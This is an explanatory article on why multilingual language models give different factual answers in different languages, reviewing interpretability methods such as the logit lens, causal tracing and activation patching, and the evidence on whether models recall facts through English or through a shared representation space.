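# Where in the forward pass cross-lingual factual answers diverge

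## What happens inside a language model between a factual question and its answer?

A multilingual language model is a program trained on text in many languages to predict how a piece of writing continues. When people use one to look up a fact, the answer can depend on the language they ask in, which researchers call cross-lingual factual inconsistency. *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Thailand's main religion. A model that completes "The main religion practiced in Thailand is" with "Buddhism" should also complete "La principale religion pratiquée en Thaïlande est le" with "bouddhisme" and "La religión principal practicada en Tailandia es el" with "budismo", but often this does not happen. Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, correctly completed 21.3 per cent of the study's 2,385 prompts about facts of this kind in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French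 and Spanish. On the held-out test set, it completed 61 per cent correctly in English and 20 per cent in the other five languages combined.

Language models do not always answer factual questions best in English. In *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025), Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues found that several models correctly placed Rashed Al Shashai in Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic but failed when asked in English, Hindi or Swahili. They tested 14 models in 13 languages, pairing each language with a country where people speak it. Llama-3-70B, the best of the 14, erred on 2.4 per cent of questions whose answer was the country paired with the question's language, and on 9.9 per cent of the others. For the smaller Llama-3-8B, the figures were 4.6 and 25.8 per cent.

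Newer open models still give different answers in different languages. In *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (July 2026), Manev took baseline measurements of four models released in 2025: Gemma 3 12B, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen 3 30B-A3B and Llama 4 Maverick. For every question, Manev collected ten free-form answers at each of two temperatures (a setting that controls how random the choice of words is) in English, German, Spanish, Bulgarian, Swedish and Korean. GPT-5.1 then converted each answer to a standard English form, so that "Francia" and "France" counted as the same. Manev compared the answers in each pair of languages by their Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when the same answers come up equally often and 1 when the two sets share no answers. The mean distance ranged from 0.1258 for Spanish and Swedish to 0.2818 for Bulgarian and Korean. Answers diverged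 much more on religion (0.3634), city of origin (0.3972) and occupation (0.4051) than on capitals (0.1253).

Chance accounts for part of these figures because the scale is steep near zero. If a model gives one answer ten times out of ten in English and nine times out of ten in Korean, the distance is already 0.23. Manev replies that the same pattern appeared at both temperatures. The distance also does not measure errors. Manev deliberately chose relations for which more than one answer can be true, such as the citizenship of the chess player Boris Spassky, so a model that answers "Russia" in one language and "France" in another has made no mistake. The baseline is good evidence that the language of the question still shifts the answer in models of this generation, but weaker evidence about how often the shift produces a false answer.

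It is hard to tell from a wrong answer in Swahili alone why the model got it wrong. The model may have failed to recognise the name, failed to find the fact, or found the fact but failed to put it into Swahili. To distinguish these cases, researchers look at the forward pass, a single run in which the model processes the prompt through all its layers and predicts what comes next.

### From tokens to a prediction

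A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an English model from 2019 that much of this research uses, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A common word may be a single token, while the name of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea becomes four: Piet, ro, Men, nea. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, 48 of them in the largest GPT-2. The vector for one token position after a given layer is called a hidden state.

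Each layer has two parts. The attention block lets a position take in information from other positions, by giving each of them a weight and adding up what they contain in proportion. It consists of several attention heads, which do this side by side with different parameters. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, a small neural network) works on every position separately. Both blocks add their output to the hidden state. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write this as a sum, which in words is

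$$\text{state after the layer} = \text{state before it} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

An MLP block processes each position separately, so information about "Thailand" can reach the end of the sentence only through attention.

In models that generate text from left to right, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, so word order matters. In "The main religion in Thailand is", "religion" comes before "Thailand" and can influence the hidden state at "Thailand". The Japanese prompts of Lu and colleagues begin with the country, so the words that specify the question come later and cannot influence the hidden state at the country's name.

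To predict the next token, the model takes the last position's hidden state after the final layer and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token. This gives a score for every token. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 4 for "Buddhism", 2 for "religion" and 1 for "Islam", their probabilities would be about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

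### How English models recall a fact

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Thailand, main religion, Buddhism). Geva and colleagues studied how an English model gets from the subject and relation to the object. They tested GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J on about 1,200 queries each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which should continue with "Apple".

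The process they describe begins with subject enrichment. In the early layers, the MLP blocks add attributes of the company to the hidden state of the last token in "Beats Music", whether or not those attributes are relevant to the question. They gather there because only the last token of a name can attend to the whole name.

Meanwhile, attention carries information about what is being asked from the words "is owned by" to the end of the prompt. This step, called relation propagation, happens in both models before the decisive information about the subject arrives there.

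Object extraction happens in the upper layers, where attention heads at the last position read the subject's enriched hidden state and copy over the attribute that fits the relation. In the Thai example, the hidden state of "Thailand" might contain information about Bangkok, rice and Buddhism. The last position already holds something like "religion", so the heads extract "Buddhism".

The evidence on where the model stores the fact is less clear. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers store facts and that attention then copies the result to the end of the prompt. Geva and colleagues found that lower MLP blocks also contribute. In the cases where attention extracted the answer, they found an attention head whose own parameters link the subject to the answer 30 per cent of the time in GPT-2 and 39 per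 cent in GPT-J. "Retrieval" is therefore best understood as a stretch of the computation, because the fact isn't stored in a single place.

Geva and colleagues kept only queries that the model answered correctly, so their account of recall doesn't describe how it fails.

### Where a second language can break the sequence

The account for English questions includes no step for changing languages. When the question is in French or Japanese, the sequence can go wrong at three points.

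The model may fail to recognise the subject. The French "Thaïlande" looks much like the English "Thailand", but the Japanese タイ shares no letters with it and enters the model as different tokens. If training has not linked タイ to the same country as "Thailand", enrichment in the early layers yields few attributes or the wrong ones. The ability to match names of the same entity across languages is called entity alignment, and studies often test it by asking the model to translate the name.

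The model may also recognise the country and still not find the fact. Many researchers hold that the middle layers represent the same content similarly across input languages, in a "shared space" or "concept space". Retrieval could fail there because information about the relation reaches the last position too weakly, or because the attention heads that extract the answer for an English prompt contribute little for a Korean one.

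Finally, the model may compute the right answer internally but output it incorrectly. If the middle layers produce something equivalent to "Buddhism", the late layers have to convert it to "budismo" or 仏教, a step that an English model with an English prompt does not need.

Each failure should leave a different trace. In a recognition failure, the attributes are already missing at the subject's last token. In a retrieval failure, the attributes are present, but the right object never appears at the end of the prompt in any language. In a conversion failure, the right object appears there in the middle layers and is then lost. These traces can be hard to tell apart because each layer builds on the ones before it. If the early layers add too little information about the subject, the model may still retrieve "Buddhism", but too weakly for it to last through the final layers. The recognition failure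 will then look like a conversion failure.

### Reading hidden states

The simplest tool for finding such traces is the logit lens, which nostalgebraist (2020) described in the blog post *interpreting GPT*. It takes the operation that a model normally performs once, after the final layer, and performs it in the middle:

$$\mathbf{p}^{\ell} = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \mathbf{h}^{\ell})$$

Here $\mathbf{h}^{\ell}$ is the hidden state after layer $\ell$ and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The result is a list of the words that would rank highest if the model stopped at that layer. For example, the abstract of the GPT-3 paper contains the phrase "model with 175", followed by "billion". When GPT-2 processed this phrase, "million" ranked first in a middle layer and a comma ranked first in the last layers. For the Thai question, Lu and colleagues say that if recall succeeds, "religion" should rank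 first at the last position in intermediate layers and "Buddhism" should replace it in later layers.

The method works because layers add to the hidden state and so tend to keep the same coordinates throughout the model. This is not guaranteed, especially in the early layers, and the lens can mislead about whether a model works in English. Geva and colleagues still used it to observe enrichment. They took the 50 highest-ranking tokens at the last token of each subject and, ignoring common words, measured the share that also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about that subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50 per cent. In GPT-2, it was 4.1 per cent for the averaged input vectors of the same names, before any layer had acted on them. The list for Iron Man included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The list for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included "Indonesia" but also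 "Thailand" and "Bangkok", so even a well-enriched subject carries some false associations.

A different way to read hidden states is to compare them with each other. Cosine similarity measures how far two vectors point in the same direction:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at a right angle and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions, regardless of their length. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), for example, have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96. To test for a shared space, researchers feed the model the same sentence in English and in Turkish and compute the cosine between the two hidden states at each layer. A high value is evidence of a shared space only if unrelated sentences score clearly lower. Even then, it shows that the states are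 similar, but not whether later layers use that similarity. Lu and colleagues used the same measure to compare late-layer MLP activity when the model answered factual questions with the activity when it was asked to translate the same answers. The average was about 0.5, which they interpret as the two tasks using partly the same machinery.

### Interfering with the forward pass

To find out whether a hidden state matters for the answer, one has to change it and see what happens. Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing for this purpose. It takes three runs. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". In the corrupted run, the experimenters add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which hides the Space Needle from the model, and the probability of "Seattle" drops. The last run repeats the corrupted one, except that a single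 hidden state, at one position and one layer, gets back its value from the clean run. The recovery in the probability of the object $o$ is the indirect effect of that hidden state:

$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

Suppose the probability of "Seattle" is 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.5 after the restoration. The indirect effect is then 0.4, half of the 0.8 drop caused by the noise.

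Over 1,000 facts in the largest GPT-2, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring the hidden state of the subject's last token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. At this "early site", the MLP blocks had a larger effect than attention, peaking at 6.6 points against 1.6. Attention was more important at a "late site" at the end of the prompt, just before the prediction. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also reports an early and a late site in four models of a different design, which fill in masked words and do not have to write from left to right.

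Causal tracing locates information, while attention knockout tests how it moves between positions. Geva and colleagues set the attention scores between two positions to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of zero. For example, they stopped the last position of "Beats Music is owned by" from drawing information directly from "Beats Music", then measured the change in the probability of "Apple". They blocked several neighbouring layers at a time, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, because information might otherwise bypass a single blocked layer. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the other words at earlier layers lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent. They infer from this order that the relation reaches the end of the prompt before the subject's attributes do. The inference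 holds only for direct transfers, since some information may have travelled through other positions before the block began.

Knockout also works on whole blocks. When Geva and colleagues set the output of ten consecutive early MLP blocks to zero at the subject's last token, the share of genuine attributes there fell by about 88 per cent. Doing the same to attention blocks lowered it by less than 30 per cent, which is why they claim that MLP blocks drive enrichment.

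To study extraction, they applied the logit lens to what attention adds to the last position. In 68.2 per cent of the GPT-2 queries, the top word in at least one of these additions was already the model's final answer, compared with 31.3 per cent for MLP blocks. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own hidden state, so attention selects it from many candidates rather than just passing on a finished result. In nearly a third of the queries, no attention block visibly extracted the answer, so the three-step account is less secure for those queries.

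Causal tracing is a form of activation patching, in which the experimenter copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying from a clean run into a corrupted one, as in causal tracing, shows which states are sufficient to restore the answer, while copying in the other direction shows which replacements break it.

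For multilingual models, the second run can use a prompt in another language instead of added noise. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) take the hidden state of the last token from an English run and insert it into a run in a different language. Suppose the source prompt is "The main religion in Italy is" and the destination prompt is "La capital de Tailandia es", which the model would normally complete with "Bangkok". If the model now produces "budismo", the inserted hidden state carried the relation but not the output language. If it produces "Buddhism", the hidden state carried both the relation and the output language. If it produces "Catholicism", the model had already extracted the answer in the English run, and the patch transferred that answer. Repeating the patch at every layer shows where the output changes from one of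 these to another.

Results of this kind depend on seemingly minor choices of method. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) shows that changing how the effect is measured, or how the prompt is corrupted, can lead to different conclusions about which parts of a model matter. It recommends swapping the subject for a similar one rather than adding noise, and gives tentative evidence that some forms of corruption push a model into states that never occur in normal use. Fierro and colleagues found that probabilities overstated the effect of some tokens compared with others, so they based their main observations on the scores before the softmax.

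### Measuring how far two languages agree

Consistency can mean that a model is right in both languages, or that it gives the same answer in both, right or wrong. The two most common measures use different definitions.

The overlap of correct answers counts only right ones. It divides the number of facts that the model gets right in both languages by the number that it gets right in at least one:

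$$\text{Overlap} = \frac{\text{correct in both languages}}{\text{correct in at least one language}}$$

If a model gets 80 of 100 facts right in English, 50 in Turkish and 45 in both, it is right in at least one language on 80 + 50 − 45 = 85 facts, and the overlap is 45/85, or 0.53. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use this measure to compare eleven languages with English on KLAR, a set of parallel facts.

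The overlap in this example is only 0.53, even though the model correctly answers in English 45 of the 50 questions it gets right in Turkish. If it got all 50 right in English, the overlap would still be only 50/80, or 0.63. If success in one language were unrelated to success in the other, we would expect 40 shared correct answers and an overlap of 40/90, or 0.44. The range between unrelated and perfectly nested knowledge is thus fairly narrow, and where it lies depends on the model's accuracy in each language. When the overlap with English rises, the model may just have become better at Turkish.

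Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, wanted a measure that does not depend on accuracy. Their RankC compares how a model ranks a fixed list of candidate answers in two languages, $l$ and $l'$. For each question, $P@j$ is the share of candidates that the two top-$j$ lists have in common. RankC takes a weighted average over all cut-offs $j$, and then the mean over all questions:

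$$\text{RankC}(l,l') = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i=1}^{|Q|}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i} w_j \cdot P@j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{-j}}{e^{-1}+e^{-2}+\dots+e^{-N_i}}$$

$|Q|$ is the number of questions and $N_i$ is the number of candidates for question $i$. The weights shrink by a factor of *e* from one rank to the next, so the top ranks carry most of the weight. Qi and colleagues give the example of a question about which language *The Godfather* was made in. The model ranks the three candidates Italian, English, Russian in English, and *italiano*, *ruso*, *inglés* in Spanish.

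| Cut-off | English list | Spanish list | Shared part | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Italian | italiano | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Italian, English | italiano, ruso | 1/2 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 3 | all three | all three | 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The products add up to 0.88, a high score for a model that is wrong in both languages. The overlap measure would leave this question out.

With ten candidates, the usual number in their dataset, the first rank alone has a weight of 0.63, so Qi and colleagues call two languages highly consistent if they score about 63 per cent or more. That threshold is somewhat low, because a shared first answer also raises the overlap at every later cut-off, and a model that always gave the same top answer in both languages would score at least about 79 per cent. The multilingual models they tested scored far lower, averaging 25 per cent across language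 pairs for BLOOM-3b and 32 per cent for mT5-large and XLM-RoBERTa-large. By the same arithmetic, BLOOM-3b gave matching top answers to at most about a third of the questions. Increasing BLOOM's size from 560 million to 3 billion parameters raised accuracy from 21 to 26 per cent but RankC only from 23 to 25.

The two measures mostly agree on which pairs of languages are close. RankC identified seven close pairs that the overlap had underrated because the model was inaccurate in one of the languages, but missed three that the overlap had identified. RankC is still used, for instance in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026). Its drawback is that it needs a fixed list of candidate answers, which has to be drawn up and translated into every language. It also misses any answer outside the list that the model would have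 given if it could answer freely.

### Why the first token is not enough

Counting correct answers requires a rule for deciding what the model answered. Studies of the forward pass often examine only the first token the model predicts, because that is the prediction the experiment covers. Geva and colleagues, for instance, accept "Wash" as the answer when the object is Washington. Liu and colleagues point out that different names can share a first token, as Antwerp and Antananarivo both begin with "Ant". A model that responds with "Ant" to a question about the capital of Madagascar could be starting either name. Liu and colleagues let the model finish its output and check whether it contains the expected name.

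The logit lens can't avoid this problem in the same way, because it shows a hidden state as a ranking of single tokens. Lu and colleagues count a middle-layer token as correct if it is part of the right answer or contains it, so "Ant" counts as correct for both cities. The risk of a false match varies by language, because a name that is one token in English may be split into several short tokens in Korean, and a short token fits more names.

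The first token can also make a right answer look wrong. A model that continues "La principale religion pratiquée en Thaïlande est" with "le" has made no error, because French puts an article before the noun. Fierro and colleagues avoid this problem by moving articles and similar filler into the prompt, so that the next token must begin the object. Lu and colleagues' French religion prompt also ends in "le". That fits "bouddhisme" and "christianisme" but not "islam", which takes "l'", so the French prompt contains a hint about the answer that the English one does not.

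## Is the fact looked up in English or in a space that belongs to no language?

A model that learned about Thailand mostly from English text can still answer a question about it in French. There are two main explanations of how the model retrieves the fact when asked in French.

According to the translation account, the model processes other languages through English, its pivot language. The early layers turn the French question into English, the middle layers recall "Buddhism" as they would for an English prompt, and the late layers translate it into "bouddhisme". Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) call this the Multilingual Workflow hypothesis in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*.

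According to the shared-space account, the middle layers represent Thailand, religion and Buddhism in a form that belongs to no language. This form may still be closer to English words than to French ones, because the training data contained much more English. The logit lens could therefore show "Buddhism" whether the model looks up the fact in English or in a shared space.

### What the logit lens showed in Llama-2

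Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) ran the first well-known test in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, using Meta's Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The training text was 89.7 per cent English and only 0.13 per cent Chinese, but the Chinese portion still came to 2.6 billion tokens.

They needed prompts whose next word was obvious and belonged to only one language, so they designed three tasks. In the translation task, the model saw four French words with their Chinese translations, then "fleur", and had to continue with 花 (flower). In the repetition task, it had to repeat a Chinese word. In the cloze task, which comes closest to factual recall, it had to name the thing a sentence described, such as the object used to play soccer and basketball. They chose 139 Chinese words that were single tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary and had single-token English translations. They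 could then compare the probabilities of 花 and "flower" at every layer. They repeated the tests in German, French and Russian, leaving out words that began with the same token as their English translation.

In the translation and cloze tasks, neither the English word nor the Chinese word had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the English word rose sharply and then declined, and the Chinese word overtook it near the end. When the 80-layer model translated into Chinese, English dominated layers 41 to 70 and Chinese dominated layers 71 to 80. The source words were German, French or Russian, so the English words did not come from the prompt.

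The repetition task gave a less uniform result. Chinese rose alongside English, while in the other three languages English still came first. Wendler and colleagues suspect that tokenization explains the difference. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55 per cent of the French words, 43 per cent of the German and 13 per cent of the Russian. The detour through English seems weaker when the model has a single token for the word.

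These results look like translation through English, but Wendler and colleagues preferred a shared space (their "concept space") that is biased towards English. Their main reason was that little of the hidden state pointed towards any word at all. They measured this with a quantity called token energy, which compares the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ with the rows $\mathbf{u}_t$ of the unembedding matrix, one for each token $t$:

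$$E(\mathbf{h})^2 = \frac{\text{mean of } \cos^2(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{u}_t) \text{ over all tokens } t}{\text{mean of } \cos^2(\mathbf{u}_s, \mathbf{u}_t) \text{ over all pairs of tokens } s, t}$$

A hidden state has an energy of 1 when it is about as close to the tokens as the tokens are to each other. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the energy stayed at around 0.2 until layer 70 and rose to about 0.3 as Chinese replaced English. So in the "English" layers, most of the hidden state lay in directions that do not affect the lens's output. Wendler and colleagues think that the model uses these directions for the concept, the context and the target language.

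A toy version of their idea shows how an English reading can come from a state that isn't English. Suppose that hidden states have three coordinates: one for language, one for the concept of a flower, and one for everything else. Let the row for "flower" be (−1, 2, 0) and the row for 花 be (2, 1, 0), so that the English word is tied more closely to the concept. The hidden state (0, 3, 8), which is neutral on language, gives "flower" a score of 6 and 花 a score of 3. Its last coordinate is the largest but affects neither score, because both rows have a 0 there. If these were the only two words in the vocabulary, the lens would give "flower" a probability of 0.95. If a later layer adds 3 to the language coordinate, the scores become 3 and 9, and the model writes 花 without having translated an English word.

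Low token energy is consistent with a shared space but doesn't prove that one exists. The part of the hidden state that the lens misses could also hold information specific to English. Wendler and colleagues acknowledge that they know little about the structure of the space they propose.

### The case for a larger role for English

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, looked at longer texts and concluded that the space is centred on English. They had four models write 720 sentences each, and counted a word as routed through English if its English equivalent appeared among the lens readings. In Mandarin, which shares no spellings with English, they counted 71 per cent of words as routed through English for Gemma-2-27B, 69 per cent for Mixtral-8x22B, 55 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B and 41 per cent for Aya-23-35B, which had the broadest multilingual training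 of the four.

The routing mostly affected nouns and verbs. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, "eau", "lac" and "soleil" appeared in English in the middle layers, but "du" and "le" did not. This counts against the simplest form of the translation account, because a model that translated whole sentences should also produce "of" and "the" in those layers.

Schut and colleagues' other main argument comes from steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden state to push the output towards a topic. For example, subtracting the hidden state for "hate" from the one for "love" gives such a vector. The team derived vectors for the same topics from sentences in five languages. The English vectors worked best, even when the prompt and the desired output were both in another language. They argue that in a truly universal space, vectors from every language would work about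 equally well.

That doesn't necessarily follow. A model trained on far more English may represent the topic more cleanly when the sentences are in English, so an English vector could be a better estimate of a direction that all the languages share. Schut and colleagues found that vectors for the same topic were fairly similar across languages, though part of each depended on the language it came from.

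They also studied facts directly, using prompts such as "The capital of Canada is" and their German, Dutch and French translations. They report that causal tracing pointed to similar layers for every language in all four models. This makes it unlikely that a model recalls Dutch facts at one depth and English facts at another. It does not distinguish between the two accounts, because both place recall in the same layers for all languages. Each language could even have its own store of facts within those layers.

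More informative is a test in which they mixed the hidden states of an English and a Dutch prompt about the same capital. If each state is the sum of a part for the fact and a part for the language, then a mixture with weight $\alpha$ on the Dutch state should leave the fact intact:

$$\alpha\,(\mathbf{h}_{\text{Ottawa}} + \mathbf{h}_{\text{Dutch}}) + (1-\alpha)\,(\mathbf{h}_{\text{Ottawa}} + \mathbf{h}_{\text{English}}) = \mathbf{h}_{\text{Ottawa}} + \alpha\,\mathbf{h}_{\text{Dutch}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{h}_{\text{English}}$$

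Accuracy on the mixed states was generally between the accuracies for the two languages. The models tended to answer in English, which Schut and colleagues take as more evidence that the space is English-centred. But the equation represents the fact with a part that is the same in both languages, as the shared-space account proposes. The tendency to answer in English could come entirely from the language part.

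Schut and colleagues suggest that their disagreement with Wendler and colleagues may be partly due to the tasks, since one study used prompts with one correct next word and the other used open-ended prompts. A model may encode a concept in several forms but use only some of them to generate text.

### Models with other training languages

If the English readings come from English training text, models trained on a different mix of languages should give different readings. Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, compared Llama-2-7B with BLOOM-560M, whose training text was 31.3 per cent English. They gave both models factual questions and used an automatic classifier to identify the language of the ten highest-ranking tokens at each layer. For Chinese questions, English tokens dominated the middle and upper layers of Llama-2. In BLOOM, the tokens in these layers came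 from a mix of languages, mainly ones written in the Latin alphabet, such as English, French and Spanish. Each model's mix was similar whatever the language of the question.

A space that looks much the same for every input language and matches none of them fits the shared-space account better. But the BLOOM result is only rough evidence. Single tokens are hard to assign to a language (Wendler and colleagues point out that "an" is common in English, French and German), BLOOM-560M is less than a tenth the size of the Llama-2 model, and Wang and colleagues themselves call BLOOM's middle layers less interpretable.

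In *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) compared three models with 13 billion parameters each, so they could separate the effect of training from that of size. The models were Llama-2; Swallow, a version of Llama-2 further trained on mostly Japanese text; and LLM-jp, trained from scratch on equal amounts of Japanese and English. Many of the 166 test words took more than one token, so the researchers multiplied the probabilities of successive tokens at the same layer.

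When the models had to produce Japanese, the lens showed English in the middle layers of Llama-2, a mixture of English and Japanese in Swallow, and mainly Japanese in LLM-jp. French and Chinese were not main training languages for any of the models. In LLM-jp's intermediate layers, Japanese was more probable than English when the target was Chinese, and English was more probable than Japanese when the target was French. A fixed pivot language would not change with the target in this way. Swallow did not follow this pattern in translation between French and Chinese, and Zhong and colleagues could not explain why.

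In one example, Zhong and colleagues asked in Japanese which month the new school term starts in Japan. Llama-2 correctly answered April, but its middle layers favoured "nine", for September, when American schools start. The right number appeared only in the later layers. In Swallow, the wrong number ranked first at only one layer, and in LLM-jp it did not appear. If this happens often, the late layers do more than translate a finished answer, and the middle layers may contain facts that are typical of the English-speaking world. But this is a single question, and "nine" may have been a strong competitor that the model had not yet ruled out.

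Balanced training does not remove English entirely. Trinley and colleagues applied the lens to Aya-23-8B, a model trained on a balanced multilingual corpus, in translation tasks covering 13 languages. When the model translated from English to Chinese, several languages were active in layers 20 to 27, including Japanese, but English was the strongest. English was also the source language, so some of its strength may come from the prompt. In Llama 3.1-8B, English dominated until the last layers, while in Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, a version of Llama-2 trained further on Chinese, Chinese dominated most layers. Across 54 translation tasks, the output language significantly affected the readings for 12 of the 13 languages, while the input language did so for only 7.

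*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) reports an even more marked case in CAT-Thinking, a model that reasons in Japanese. When the model read an English exam question, the lens showed mostly Japanese tokens from the early layers onwards.

The language that appears in the middle layers depends on the model's training data. Either account could explain this. The model might translate into its strongest language, or it might have a shared space that lies closest to the words most common in its training data. The mixtures of languages in BLOOM, Swallow and LLM-jp are harder to explain as translation into a single pivot language.

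### What the lens cannot show

The logit lens will return words from some language even if the hidden state represents a concept without any language. An English reading therefore shows that the state is close to English output words, but not that the model is computing in English.

The lens is also least reliable in the early layers, which matter most for testing the translation account. If a model translates a French question into English before recalling the answer, it has to do so early. In Llama-2, the lens readings in the first half of the layers had an entropy of around 14 bits, close to the 15 bits of a uniform guess among 32,000 tokens. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, uses only the last ten layers for this reason. The lens results described above concern words that a model is about to write, and none of them shows a model translating a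 French question into English.

Different methods of reading the same hidden states give different answers. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compares the ordinary logit lens, the tuned lens and a Gaussian mixture model. The tuned lens first applies a correction, learned for each layer, that predicts the final hidden state from the current one. The Gaussian mixture model does not use the vocabulary. It treats each language's hidden states as a cloud of points and estimates which cloud a new state belongs to.

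On question-answering prompts in languages other than English, the ordinary lens gave English much more weight, and the prompt's language less, than the other methods did. The ordinary lens and the clouds differed most in moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1, roughly between the middle of the network and three quarters of the way through. In Apertus, one of the most multilingual models in the study, both gave English little weight.

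The other methods have weaknesses of their own, so their results don't show that the ordinary lens is wrong. Wendler and colleagues deliberately avoided the tuned lens because it learns to predict the final output and would tend to erase an intermediate English stage. A hidden state could fall into the Turkish cloud and still contain a language-neutral concept, or even an English one, together with the information that the output should be in Turkish. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that each method captures a different aspect of multilingual processing, and that none directly reveals a single internal language.

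### Evidence that does not depend on the lens

Some researchers have instead broken the model's activity down into features, which are directions that become active for a recognisable kind of input. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained their own small models to control which languages were in the training text. A cross-layer transcoder is an additional network trained to reproduce the output of a model's MLP blocks from a small number of active features. Each feature is computed from the hidden state at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones.

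For each feature $f$, they counted the text sequences in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese in which it was active. With $p_l$ as the share of these sequences that were in language $l$, they computed the entropy, which they scaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$H(f) = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \log p_l$$

A feature active only in Arabic scores 0, one divided equally between English and French scores 0.43, and one equally common in all five languages scores 1. In 12-layer models with about 178 million parameters, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again at the end. The pattern was similar whether English made up 90 or 20 per cent of the training text.

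High entropy is not enough to refute the translation account. If a model translated everything into English, its English features would activate for French and Chinese text too, and they would score as multilingual. The more important result comes from a model that Harrasse and colleagues trained only on French, German, Arabic and Chinese, in equal parts. Its entropy showed the same rise and fall, with a peak in layers 5 and 6, even though the model had no English to translate into and no dominant language to take its place.

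English is therefore not necessary for languages to share features in the middle layers, at least in small models. A larger model trained mostly on English could still rely on it more. Harrasse and colleagues found similar patterns in Llama-3.2-1B but not in their own four-layer models, where every layer scored about the same. Their worked examples, which included seasons, weekdays and opposites, were also simpler than most factual questions. The examples show that languages share features, but not that a model uses those features to retrieve a fact such as the religion of Thailand.

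Anthropic used the same kind of tool on a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and traced which features influenced the answer. The same core features for smallness and for opposites were active across languages. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym, still in the language of the question. English had an advantage because the shared features for largeness were connected more directly to English output words than to those of other languages. These findings are close to what Wendler and colleagues proposed for Llama-2, but the evidence comes from a few short prompts.

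Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, found a similar separation with activation patching. They chose sentences that a model translated well in one direction, such as from Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as from Kashmiri to Chinese. They then copied the hidden state of the last token from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. In the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B, copying it at layer 16 switched most outputs to English, whether the state came from the same sentence or another one. The sentence's content began to matter clearly at layer 17.

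They repeated the test with multiple-choice reading questions, which the model answered with a letter. Copying the state from the same question in another language gave 22 per cent accuracy at layer 16 and 71 per cent at layer 17. Copying a state from a different question never gave accuracy much above chance.

In Gemma, then, a push towards English can exist without any content. Such a push, rather than recall in English, may explain some of the English that the lens shows in middle layers. But in the runs that switched to English, the good prompt had asked for an English translation, so the switch alone does not show that English is the default. Translation and reading comprehension prompts also contain the content, whereas a factual question requires the model to supply it.

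On balance, the evidence favours a shared space biased towards the languages that dominate training. The bias can be strong, and in a model like Llama-2 it may be hard to distinguish from translation in practice.

### Where each account expects answers to diverge

If a model looks facts up in English, answers should diverge where the model converts between English and another language. The early layers might fail to turn タイ into the equivalent of "Thailand", or the late layers might fail to turn "Buddhism" into 仏教. Between these two steps, a Japanese question would use the same recall process as an English one. Once the model has correctly interpreted the name and the question, it should find every fact that it can find when asked in English.

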